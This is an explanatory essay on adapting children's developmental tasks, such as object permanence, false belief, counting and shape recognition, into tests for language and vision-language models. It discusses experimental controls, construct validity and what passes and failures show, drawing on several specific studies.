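# Child development tests for language models: shape, counting and rule-following

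## How tests of children's thinking are built

Developmental psychologists study how people's abilities change from infancy onwards. Much of their evidence about thinking comes from developmental tasks, which test what infants or children of a given age can perceive, understand or do. Researchers now give such tasks to language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They test whether a model applies a new name to other things of the same shape, as young children tend to, whether it can count, and whether it can follow one rule and then switch to another. But psychologists designed these tasks for small children, so we may learn very little from them about a language model.

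A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Developers typically start from an existing language model and convert each image into the kind of numbers the model already uses to represent words (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*).

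AI researchers mostly measure models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule, so anyone can run a new model on it and compare the result with older ones. Developmental tasks can be turned into benchmarks. For *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) used a language model to turn 19 classic child tasks into multiple-choice questions. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that benchmark studies nearly always report only accuracy. Developmental psychologists, by contrast, rarely care about a single score and usually look for a difference in results between two versions of an event or between two ages.

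### Behaviour in place of explanation

Babies, unlike adults, cannot tell an experimenter what they saw or why they responded as they did, and even a talkative three-year-old may be unable to explain a choice. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, credits the psychologist Eleanor Gibson with much of the solution to this problem. Gibson relied on the fact that infants and animals explore without being told to. Her "visual cliff" tested whether infants could see depth without requiring them to answer questions. It was a raised platform with a sheet of invisible glass on either side. Through the glass, one side looked like a small step down and the other like a long drop. Crawling infants typically refused to cross the deep side, even when a parent called to them and tapped on the glass.

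Infants too young to crawl can be tested by where they look. In the simplest looking test, an experimenter shows two displays side by side, and an observer who cannot see the displays judges which one the infant looks at more. Richard Held and his collaborators used this method with stereo glasses and found that, between 10 and 20 weeks of age, most infants start to prefer surfaces that vary in depth. In another method, called habituation, the experimenter repeats one event until the infant gets bored and looks away sooner, then shows a new one. If the infant then looks longer, it can tell the two events apart.

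The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation. Infants see one event that fits a rule about the world and another that breaks it. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) argues that this is a different kind of test, because it depends on surprise rather than boredom with the old event. In one experiment it describes, which used no habituation, a gloved hand let go of a box either on a platform or in midair, and the box stayed put both times. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the box in midair, as if they had expected it to fall.

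Reaching gives a different kind of evidence because the infant has to choose or persist. *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* adapts a task in which 14-month-olds watch several objects go into an opaque box and then take some of them out. Researchers measure how long the infants keep searching the box by hand, and infants search longer when an object is still inside.

When children understand speech, the experimenter can ask them to point to a picture, hand over a stated number of toys (the give-N task) or sort cards by colour and then by shape. Many of these tasks are forced choices, in which the child picks from a fixed set of answers. Forced choices are easy to score but also easy to pass by luck. A child who guesses between two boxes will be right half the time, which is the chance level for that task, and will get four trials right in a row about one time in sixteen. Researchers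 therefore need several trials or many children before a string of right answers is good evidence that the children aren't guessing.

### What goes into a task

Unfamiliar materials stop a child from succeeding on memory alone. The psychologist T. G. R. Bower reported that seven-week-olds reacted differently when an object slid behind something than when it dissolved, and took this as a sign that they knew the covered object was still there. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, objected that familiarity alone could produce the same reaction, because babies constantly see things pass behind other things and almost never see them dissolve. Tests of word learning use made-up names for made-up objects for a similar reason.

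Instructions have to be short, because a child who misreads the question can fail for that reason alone. Children can misunderstand even simple wording. One of the classic tasks that Dhole collects tests whether children understand that moving things around doesn't change their number, and it matters in this task whether the rearrangement looks deliberate or accidental. An adult who spreads out a row of counters on purpose and then asks about their number may seem to be hinting that something has changed.

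Practice trials take the place of instructions for infants. Before the search task with the box, the experimenter hides an object in it, takes the object out again, and then encourages the infant to find one. An infant who has never seen anything come out of the box has no reason to reach in. Practice can also supply information that infants need for the test. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which 11-month-olds watched a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. These infants then looked longer when a small cylinder sent the bug to the end of the track than when a large one did. Other infants, who had first seen the medium cylinder send the bug to the end, looked equally at both.

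The bug experiment is a strong design because both groups saw the same test events. Any appeal of a small cylinder or a long roll was the same for both groups, but only the first had reason to be surprised. The second group served as a control condition, a changed version of the test for which some alternative explanation predicts a different result. In the experiment with the midair box, the control was a hand that never let go, and the infants' preference disappeared.

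Controls can rule out only the alternative explanations that somebody has thought of. Mitchell describes a well-known 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes struggle up a hill. A "helper" pushed it up and a "hinderer" pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. The experimenters had run several controls, and the result looked solid at the time. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes only. When they changed which scenes included the bounce, the infants' choices followed it. The first group replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal hard to recognise. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

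The adults in the room can also give the answer away. In Baillargeon and colleagues' 1985 experiment, parents wore glasses that blocked their view, and the two observers who timed the infant's gaze could not see the events. The precautions have changed little. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* tested babies at home over Zoom and had parents close or cover their eyes.

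A good task comes with results by age, which show when an ability usually appears and help to check the test itself. If ten-month-olds fail a task, the apparatus may be at fault, but this is less likely if 18-month-olds pass the same task.

### Object permanence: having an ability and showing it

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied it by hiding toys. He observed that infants younger than about nine months do not try to lift a cloth that covers an attractive toy, even though they can grasp both cloths and toys. He concluded that for a young infant the toy has stopped existing. *Investigating the social environment of the A-not-B search task* describes a further mistake, made by infants who have just begun to search. After finding an object several times in one place, they often look there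 again even though they have watched someone hide it in another. This error is a case of perseveration, which means carrying on with an old response after it has stopped being right. Piaget took it as a sign that the infants' grasp of permanence was still fragile.

The first inference has a gap. The infant must move the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and Piaget's own observations showed that infants only start to chain actions in this way at about nine months. A younger infant might therefore know where the toy is and still not reach for it. Psychologists separate competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular test. A child who has the ability can still fail because of the test's task demands, meaning everything it requires besides that ability. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, write that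 researchers looked for other methods because failures on action tasks are difficult to interpret.

Baillargeon and colleagues removed the demand for action. They sat 21 infants, about five and a half months old on average, in front of a wooden screen that swung up from the floor, over and down the other side, like a drawbridge. Each infant watched it make this 180-degree swing until looking time over three trials in a row had fallen to half its starting level. The experimenters then placed a bright yellow box behind the screen, in its path. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event it carried on through the full 180 degrees as though the box had gone. (A one-way mirror and a switch of the lights let the experimenters swap in a second, identical screen with nothing behind it.)

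The test compares a new event with an impossible one. An infant who had forgotten the box should have found the 120-degree swing more interesting, because it was new. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible 180-degree swing. They might simply have preferred larger swings, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 22 other infants and the box off to one side, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) later extended the result to four-and-a-half-month-olds, and to three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

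Five-month-old infants seem to know that the box is there, yet they do not search for hidden toys. Baillargeon and colleagues doubted that forgetting was the reason, since their infants had remembered the box for at least three seconds, and perhaps for as long as ten, and few search tasks require longer. They thought it more likely that young infants cannot yet combine two actions into a plan. On this account, infants understand that hidden objects still exist months before they can show it by searching.

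Measuring how long infants look may make them seem more capable than they are, just as asking them to search may make them seem less capable. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm...*, review a later version of the drawbridge experiment by Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson. Infants in that version also looked longer at the impossible event, but they looked longer at any 180-degree swing, and at any event with the box in it, possible or not. Pätzold and Liszkowski instead measured pupil width, which increases with surprise and mental effort and does not depend on how long an infant looks. Their infants watched a toy either stop in a doorway or travel on out of sight. The door closed for two seconds, then opened on the same empty space in both cases. Only the infants who had seen the toy stop had reason to expect it there. At 18 months, infants' pupils were wider when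 the toy should have been there, but at ten months they were not.

Visual novelty alone does not seem to explain why infants look longer at unexpected events. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old, covering expectations about objects and about people's actions. They measured the surprise effect as looking time at the unexpected event minus looking time at the expected one, and the novelty effect as looking time at the expected event minus looking time at the last habituation or familiarisation event. The surprise effect was about 2.1 seconds and the novelty effect about 1.7. If surprise were only a response to visual novelty, the same factors should make both effects larger or smaller, but they did not. Full habituation was associated with a larger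 novelty effect but made no difference to the surprise effect. The surprise effect was smaller in older infants, while the novelty effect did not change with age.

That is good evidence against the claim that infants in these studies respond only to how things look. It is weaker evidence about object permanence, and Kunin and colleagues found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would inflate the surprise effect. Paulus (2022) argues that researchers should give up the method altogether, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. Even on a cautious reading, failure to search does not show that an infant lacks the concept. It is much less certain whether a long look at five months reflects the same understanding as searching under a cloth at nine months.

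As with object permanence, whether children seem to understand that others can hold false beliefs depends on the test. In a familiar one, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look, children under four tend to pick the box, where the marble really is. But Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes toddlers of two and a half who heard a similar story while looking at a picture book, and who looked at the picture of the character searching in the wrong place. Those who think younger children already understand false beliefs say that the spoken question overwhelms them, because they must process the language and also hold back what they know. Others think that the understanding itself develops later, through experience with people.

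### Stages, core knowledge and what is innate

From his observations, Piaget theorized that children build their knowledge by acting on the world and pass through four stages (sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete operational and formal operational), each with its own kind of logic. Gelman (2024), in *Cognitive Development*, reports that psychologists have kept the idea of the child as an active builder but largely rejected the stages. The stage theory understates young children's abilities, overstates how logical adults are, and doesn't account for how uneven a child's thinking is at any one age.

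Elizabeth Spelke, one of the drawbridge experimenters, argues by contrast that infants are born with at least six systems of core knowledge, which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She holds that these systems work automatically and stay in use throughout life, and that later learning adds to them rather than replacing them. They also have odd limits. In one experiment she cites, a toy duck and a child's shoe appeared alternately from opposite sides of a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, ten-month-olds showed no sign of expecting two objects. Infants of that age seem to track objects by location and movement, but not yet by kind.

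Piaget thought that infants construct this concept over many months, whereas Spelke thinks it is one of the foundations on which they construct everything else. People who write tests for models sometimes mix the two accounts. Li and colleagues, for instance, arrange twelve abilities that they call core knowledge under Piaget's stages.

Researchers still dispute whether any of this knowledge is innate. Cain compares the core-knowledge view with two rivals. Rational constructivists, such as Alison Gopnik, hold that children start with rough theories and soon replace them as evidence comes in, much as scientists do. Michael Tomasello emphasizes inborn capacities for sharing goals and attention with other people more than inborn knowledge of particular subjects. It is hard to decide between these views using looking-time results because, as Margoni and colleagues concede, evidence that infants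 of a certain age have an expectation typically reveals little about how they acquired it.

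## Deciding what a pass or a failure would show

Language models' scores leave as much unexplained as infants' looking times do, so researchers need to decide what they want to learn before choosing a task. Some want to measure what a model can do, some want to find out how it reaches its answers, and others want to use it to study how children learn. A score that is good evidence for one purpose may be nearly useless for another.

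### Three aims and the evidence they need

A company that wants a model to count boxes in warehouse photographs needs to know whether the model will keep getting the number right in new photographs, whether or not it counts as a child does. A test score helps with this only if the test has construct validity, which means that its scores reflect the general ability the testers want to measure (the construct), such as understanding number, and not something else.

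Researchers often don't defend the link between a test and the ability it is meant to measure. In a Twitter thread, the developmental psychologist Frank (2023) imagined a scientist testing people the way researchers test models. The scientist stops somebody in the street, asks one question about graph colouring (a standard problem in computer science), and announces, based on the answer, that people can or cannot solve such problems. Frank wanted dozens of questions, repeated runs, and an argument that the questions measure the intended ability.

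Even careful designers can be wrong about what a pass shows. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) illustrates this with the Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012. The test used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and asked what was too small. Replacing "small" with "large" reverses the answer, so the designers thought a test-taker would need knowledge of the world to get both right. By 2020, language models scored above 90%. Other researchers then cut the first half of the sentences, leaving only "because it's too small", and models still picked the intended noun more often than chance. Nothing in that fragment favours the suitcase over the trophy, so some of the original success must have come from associations between words.

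Psychologists who use models to study learning also need to know what the model learned from. In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) wanted to know which abilities a system can pick up from text alone, so they turned twelve experiments on children into text for LaMDA, a Google language model. LaMDA did well on social and moral questions and badly on cause and effect. If a text-trained model answers as children do, the text must have contained enough information to support those answers. A failure is harder to interpret, because either the information wasn't in the text or the model didn't extract it.

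Even a success wouldn't show that children learn in the same way. In a separate article on this gap in data, Frank (2023) puts the language that models receive at four or five orders of magnitude more than children get, which is at least ten thousand times as much. A model may extract from billions of sentences what a child learns by dropping spoons. Later training makes the comparison harder still. Developers usually have people rate a model's answers, and then adjust the model towards the answers that people prefer. Kosoy and colleagues point out that this may remove the very mistakes that would tell a psychologist what the text had failed to teach. (LaMDA had not gone through this kind of training.)

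*The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* (2023) argues that models produce human-like language through a process unlike ours, so studying them reveals little about how people acquire language. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think the debate needs more nuance.

To find out how a model reaches its answers, a researcher needs a situation in which different methods would lead to different behaviour. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with a hypothesis that the system will do one thing if it has a certain ability and another if it doesn't. The pattern of answers then matters more than the total score.

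Melanie Mitchell's group found that models often solved ConceptARC puzzles without using the intended rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. In results Mitchell presented in 2025, o3 (an OpenAI model) and two other reasoning models stated the intended rule for only about 70% of the grids they got right, compared with about 90% for people. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains that many of the other rules relied on superficial details, such as the code numbers that stood for colours. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct grids, but about three in ten of the right answers would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether models use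 concepts such as "horizontal" and "inside".

The aim also affects the choice of model. Companies rarely disclose what they trained their closed models on, and they can change or withdraw a model at any time. Ivanova therefore recommends open models for basic research on cognition, but still sees practical value in testing closed ones, which are often the most capable.

### Why borrow from developmental psychology

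Children's behaviour has long misled developmental psychologists. A child who says something clever may understand it, or may be repeating an adult or saying what has earned praise before. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) write in *Imitation versus Innovation* that a conversation with a child, however compelling, is only the start of a proper research programme, and that the same should hold for AI. Kosoy and colleagues add that unfamiliar materials and control conditions can be as useful with models as with children. Frank (2023) compares children to aliens in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, because with both, a scientist must ask whether a strange mind has the same concepts as ours.

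Psychologists who study animals face the same problem. Voudouris, who belongs to a Cambridge group that studies AI systems as if they were new species, retells a nineteenth-century story about a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch. Watching the cat open the same door fifty times wouldn't have shown how it did this, but changing the door could have. If the cat understood latches, it should have been able to open a slightly different door. If it had learned by trial and error, a new design would probably have defeated it, and if it had linked the trick to the colour of the door, repainting the door would have been enough to stop it.

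Hagendorff and colleagues also give practical reasons to study behaviour. Researchers can run behavioural experiments on models whose inner workings are secret or too complicated to follow, and a model's behaviour is what its users encounter. Luo, Li and Deng (2025) give a more ambitious reason in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*. They think that models are unreliable at hard tasks because the models lack simple abilities that children acquire early, and that children's tests can reveal which abilities are missing.

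### An early comparison: choosing a tool

In 2023, Yiu and colleagues tested children, adults and models on the same problems. In one problem, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The pot would do the sleeve's job, although it looks nothing like one. The lid goes with coffee but wouldn't help, and the succulent is irrelevant. To ask about association alone, the researchers also had participants choose which of the same objects goes best with the sleeve.

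The study tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. On the association question, children gave the expected answer 88.4% of the time and adults 84.9%. On the problem itself, children chose the useful object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7% (guessing would give about 33%). The researchers put the same questions to five language models: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude, Google's FLAN-T5 and BigScience's Bloomz. The paper gives no percentages for the models, but reports that they were almost as good as people at association and much worse than the children at choosing a tool, where they tended to pick the lid.

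This result measures ability as of early 2023 and is no guide to current models. It still has some value as evidence about method, because word association would lead a model to pick the lid, whereas a model that was simply confused should have picked the succulent about as often.

Yiu and colleagues mainly wanted to learn what imitation can achieve without contact with the world, and they concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of invention. Their caution is justified, because five models missed the answer but a later model trained on the same kind of text could find it. They also wondered whether a text-only version of a problem about physical objects put the models at a disadvantage, so they tried the image generator DALL-E 2. It drew people using ordinary tools reasonably well but could not show how the unusual ones would help.

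### Can a test survive the move?

People who design tests for infants can assume that their participants have bodies, have spent months watching solid objects collide, and have never read psychology research. A language model has learned very differently, and may have read the original study or thousands of passages similar enough to supply the answer. Mitchell calls it an anthropomorphic assumption to think that a test that works well for people must also work for a system that can memorise on this scale.

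*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) puts the objection in terms of measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Without it, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups, so comparing their scores is not valid. Few people who give human tests to models check for this first.

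Researchers who have checked whether psychometric tests work on language models have mostly found problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews several failures. Three models that took a standard personality questionnaire tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in human answers. In another study, models gave more socially desirable answers as they were asked more questions, shifting by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and more capable models shifted further. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some were negatively correlated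 with it.

I would not be so quick to extend these findings to children's tasks.

Adult questionnaires mostly ask a model to describe or judge, and the answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Hagendorff and colleagues separate such self-reports from experiments, in which researchers infer an ability from what the system does. For example, researchers can see that a child handed over four toys when asked for three, without relying on the child's opinion of its own counting.

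Early studies gave language models adult intelligence tests and found humanlike abilities. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews these studies and concludes that their claims may be misleading, because performance often collapsed when researchers changed the tasks slightly.

How much the objection matters depends on the aim. To claim that a model counts like a four-year-old, a researcher has to compare two groups, which requires measurement invariance, that is, a score of 70% has to mean the same thing for a model and a child. A researcher doesn't need that assumption to test whether a particular change to a task alters one model's answers, because the model is compared only with itself. The researcher must still show that the change affects the model in the intended way.

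Researchers can also keep the idea behind a human test but design new tasks that suit language models, as *Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) recommends. The paper also compares models' scores on cognitive tests with their performance on ordinary benchmarks and interactive games. Scores for causal and logical reasoning correlated with both, while scores for social skills and executive functions (the mental skills that control attention and behaviour) correlated more with the games. These correlations can't prove that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, but a borrowed test that predicts nothing else a model does is probably not worth keeping.

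### How far a result should move an opinion

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having some ability, and models with the ability pass a test for it 90% of the time. How much we learn from a pass then depends on how often models without the ability also pass.

Suppose 90% of models with an ability pass a test for it, and 20% of models without it also pass. Out of 200 models, half of which have the ability, 90 with it and 20 without it will pass. The probability that a model which passes has the ability is 90/(90 + 20), or 82%. If shortcuts let 80% of the models without the ability pass, that probability falls to 90/(90 + 80), or 53%. This is barely above the 50% we started with, even though models with the ability are as likely to pass as before.

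A test can therefore be informative about a child but not about a model. A three-year-old who lacks the ability may have few other ways to pass, while a model that lacks it may have many. Models also have no equivalent of children's results by age. Nobody has one group of models known to have the ability and another known to lack it, so the 20% or 80% has to come from indirect evidence, such as control conditions.

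More tests help if they don't share a weakness. If a model passes two tests of the first kind, and the chances of passing each by a shortcut are independent, the probability that it has the ability rises from 82% to about 95%. If the same shortcut works on both, the second pass adds no evidence. For this reason, Ivanova finds good results on 20 reasoning tasks with varied content and formats much more convincing than a good result on one.

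The same calculation works for failures. In the first example, 10 models with the ability fail and so do 80 without it, so a failure cuts the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to 11%. Suppose instead that the pictures are hard to read or the instructions are confusing, and that 60 of the 100 models with the ability fail for that reason. If 80 of the others still fail, the probability after a failure is 60/(60 + 80), or 43%, not much lower than the initial 50%. Mitchell's group saw something like this when it presented ConceptARC as images. The models did badly, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

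### From a toddler's task to the foundation of reasoning

In 2023, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* asked how to make sense of a machine that "passes the bar exam but flunks preschool". In one of its examples, GPT-3 had to work out how to move gumballs from one bowl to another, and mostly proposed elaborate schemes that made no mechanical sense. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* that leading AI agents still often fail at tasks a child finds easy, although their own experiments test whether agents can imitate children of particular ages.

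Luo and colleagues think such failures show that models lack the simple abilities on which people build complex ones. For instance, a child first learns that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change their number, which prepares the child for arithmetic. Models don't learn in this order, because they are trained on simple and advanced material together. Luo and colleagues believe this explains why models fail at easy tasks and why small changes to a hard task can cause errors. They cite GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, which came close to human performance at understanding intentions, an ability they say develops at six or seven at the earliest. But it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from another position, which children can do at about three.

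Failing a toddler's task does not show that a model cannot reason. AI systems now prove theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Proving a new theorem directly demonstrates the ability to prove theorems, whereas a test score would only be indirect evidence of it. If a model can do this and still fails a toddler's task, then either it has the toddler's ability and the task did not elicit it, or it can do advanced mathematics without that ability.

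Luo and colleagues suggest that a model may contain basic knowledge but be unable to retrieve it, because the knowledge is scattered across countless examples and not stated clearly in any of them. They also admit that their explanation only works if complex abilities depend on simple ones in models as they do in people. Many philosophers, however, think that quite different mechanisms could produce the same intelligence.

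A narrower conclusion is easier to defend. If a model repeatedly misjudges what someone across the table can see, and the pictures and instructions aren't causing the errors, it has a problem with visual perspective. That could matter a great deal if the model is controlling a robot, though it may not matter at all when it is writing a proof.

A missing foundation may still explain why models are unreliable. To test this, Luo and colleagues propose using physics software to generate huge numbers of variations on children's experiments, training models on them, and seeing whether the models become more robust in real-world situations. If training on perspective-taking also made models more reliable on harder spatial problems, that would be good evidence for a foundation. If it only raised their perspective-taking scores, the models would have learned only to pass the test.

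## Turning a child's task into text or pictures

Children do developmental tasks with toys, puppets and picture books, which they can look at, listen to and touch. To give a model the same task, testers have to convert it into text or pictures. This usually removes some of the work the child had to do and adds other work, and both changes affect the model's score.

### Describing the scene in words

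When Kosoy and colleagues rewrote their twelve experiments for LaMDA, they copied the published wording wherever experimenters had asked children a question aloud. They described puppet shows in words, and where the original study had measured looking time or visual preference, they asked LaMDA what it would prefer. They also kept the control questions. In the false-belief story, for example, they asked LaMDA where the toy really was as well as where its owner would think it was.

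In pilot work, LaMDA cited the original papers in its replies, so the researchers changed names, objects and colours. The story of Sally and Anne became one about Rose and Eliza. Made-up words no longer ensured that a task was unfamiliar. Psychologists invented "blicket" so that no child would know it, but the word is now common in the research literature.

Kosoy and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 10. LaMDA got a ten if it answered everything correctly and as children do, a five if it partly did so, and a zero if it failed a control question. They ran each prompt ten times and averaged the scores. LaMDA scored 8.47 on social understanding, 5.12 on understanding what others believe, 5.08 on objects and actions, and 1.79 on cause and effect. The paper's appendix gives a second set of averages, apparently out of five, with the same areas at the top and bottom. The paper describes the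 two middle scores as "at chance", but free-text ratings have no chance level, and a five on this scale means a partly childlike answer.

LaMDA's scores varied a good deal between experiments. It scored 8.0 on object permanence but 3.0 on a task about goals. In that task, a person repeatedly reaches for one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the test-taker must predict the next reach. LaMDA readily offered to help someone who had dropped something, but unlike children, it sometimes offered even when the person had dropped it on purpose.

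Kosoy and colleagues had wondered whether LaMDA would do best on the tasks children master first, but it failed some that infants pass and did better on others that children pass years later. They suggest that people may gain much of their social understanding through language, while learning about causes depends more on exploring the world.

The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the high scores. LaMDA's only perfect ten came on the helper and hinderer task. Infants in that experiment must work out that one shape is trying to climb the hill and that another is helping it. In the text version, as the paper summarises it, one character helps another towards a goal, a third gets in the way, and LaMDA says whether it would rather deal with the helper or the hinderer. Because the description already identifies the goal and the help, LaMDA needed only to associate helping with being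 liked, an association that is common in written English. Yet whether infants could recognise the climber's goal was a central point in the dispute over the original experiment.

A tester could describe only the movements. A circle goes halfway up a slope and slides back, twice. A triangle comes from below and touches it, and they go to the top together. Later a square comes from above and touches the circle, and they go to the bottom together. A model that picks the triangle has at least had to infer that the triangle helped the circle. But the tester has still done some of the infant's work by picking out the three shapes and leaving out details that could mislead, such as a bounce at the top of the hill.

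The object permanence item has a similar weakness. Kosoy and colleagues asked LaMDA whether a car still existed when it drove behind a curtain. The word "behind" nearly answers the question, since a car has to exist to be behind something.

Describing a task in text can also make it harder. In another experiment, several birds flew behind a curtain one after another, and LaMDA had to keep a total across several sentences and then give the final number. It scored 2.0. Infants in this kind of study show what they expect by how long they look, so they never have to state a number. LaMDA's low score may reflect trouble with keeping and reporting a total more than a lack of knowledge about hidden objects.

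### Drawing with typed characters

Testers can also draw with typed characters, which even a text-only model can read. Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, used this method for a set of simple games, partly because they hoped it would reduce contamination. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

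In the shape game, the model sees a grid of 0s in which a group of 1s forms a shape, and chooses between circle, rectangle, triangle and cross. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-3.5 named 29% of the shapes correctly, GPT-4 92% and GPT-4o 97%. GPT-3.5 was right about 72% of the crosses but only 4% of the squares, which suggests that it tended to answer "cross" regardless of the shape. The game never showed a circle, and the other three shapes counted equally towards the total, so a model that always answered "cross" would have scored 33%, more than GPT-3.5 did.

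A child can see a triangle at a glance, but a language model receives the grid row by row. Two 1s that touch vertically on the page are a whole row apart in the text, so the model has to work out that they line up. This difficulty may be useful in a test of whether a model can reconstruct a layout from text. In a test of whether it knows what a triangle is, the difficulty is a task demand separate from the knowledge being tested. We therefore can't tell from GPT-3.5's failures whether it lacked that knowledge or the ability to reconstruct the layout.

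The assembly game replaces LEGO bricks with coordinates and colours. A construction is valid if no bricks overlap and every brick locks on to another. Two four-peg bricks that start two pegs apart overlap if they are on the same layer, but lock together if one is a layer higher. Carvalho and colleagues asked the models to judge whether 800 constructions were valid, and half of them were. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better than guessing, while GPT-4o reached 75% accuracy at its best setting. When the models had to design valid constructions, at most 1% of GPT-3.5's designs were valid, 2% of GPT-4's and 36% of GPT-4o's.

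Real bricks give a child constant feedback. Two bricks can't occupy the same space, and an unattached brick falls off. The text version lacks this feedback and requires arithmetic with coordinates, so it is closer to checking a building plan than to playing with LEGO.

ChildPlay also includes board games against an opponent that moves at random. GPT-4 won up to 77% of its games of noughts and crosses but at most 4% of its games of Battleship. The models lost at Battleship mainly by making illegal moves. All four models could explain the games and describe good strategy when asked.

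### The same puzzle in two formats

*Species of Mind* (2025), which gave tests of cognitive development to ChatGPT 5.0, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek, shows how much the format alone can matter. One test used a four-by-four grid in which a square, triangle, circle and cross must each appear exactly once in every row and column. Some cells are empty and one has a question mark, and the test-taker chooses the shape that belongs in the marked cell from four options. Children get close to a perfect score by about age eight.

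The researchers first uploaded the puzzles as a PDF file. Gemini and DeepSeek called them impossible or gave irrelevant answers, and ChatGPT and Grok did very badly. When the researchers gave the models a screenshot of each puzzle instead, ChatGPT and Gemini solved all of them, and Grok improved but still did worse than the eight-year-olds. DeepSeek did not accept the screenshots and asked for the contents of each cell in words (triangle, empty, circle, square). It also did better with that description.

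The logic of the puzzles was the same throughout, so the models probably struggled with the PDF because they had trouble reading it. As with the image version of ConceptARC, a poor score understated the models' ability. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that four leading chatbots could not solve puzzles that most eight-year-olds can.

Whether DeepSeek's verbal version is a fair test depends on what it is meant to measure. The designers wanted to measure how well people combine several relations at once and didn't intend seeing a square to be difficult, so describing the cells seems reasonable. It would be a poor test of visual reasoning, because the model gets a description instead of having to interpret an image. Grok and DeepSeek also seem to have solved the puzzles by turning them into words and working through the combinations, which took them 4 to 20 minutes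 per puzzle, while ChatGPT and Gemini took seconds.

The comparison has a serious flaw, because some of DeepSeek's improvement came after the researchers told it that its choice was wrong and invited it to try again. With four options, the chance of guessing correctly is 25% on the first attempt and rises to 50% within two attempts.

In a broader test of reasoning, ChatGPT averaged 90.4% and university students 69.6%, but the students did better than the models on items with visual and spatial information. *Profiles of Mind* (2026), a later paper on the same four chatbots, also reports that all of them underperformed on visual-spatial tasks.

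### Old pictures, rebuilt pictures and new ones

The most direct way to test a vision-language model is to show it the pictures that children saw, but there may be very few of them. For example, the NIH Baby Toolbox is a set of standard tests for children aged 1 to 42 months, which a team working for the US National Institutes of Health released in February 2025. Most of its tests have only a couple of items. Psychologists can give a few items to hundreds of children, but a researcher testing one model needs many items to tell ability from luck.

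Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM-V2*, had a further reason not to reuse the originals. They had trained a small "baby model" from scratch on video from head-mounted cameras worn by three infants between about 6 and 32 months old. The Toolbox's cartoons looked nothing like that video. In one Toolbox test, the task is to pick which of two animals has more of the same object. The baby model got 13 of the 24 original items right, about what guessing would give (reported in the paper's supplement). It scored 99.7% on a rebuilt version that used objects cut out of the infants' videos. But it had also been trained on thousands of examples of the rebuilt version, so unfamiliar drawings may not explain the whole gap.

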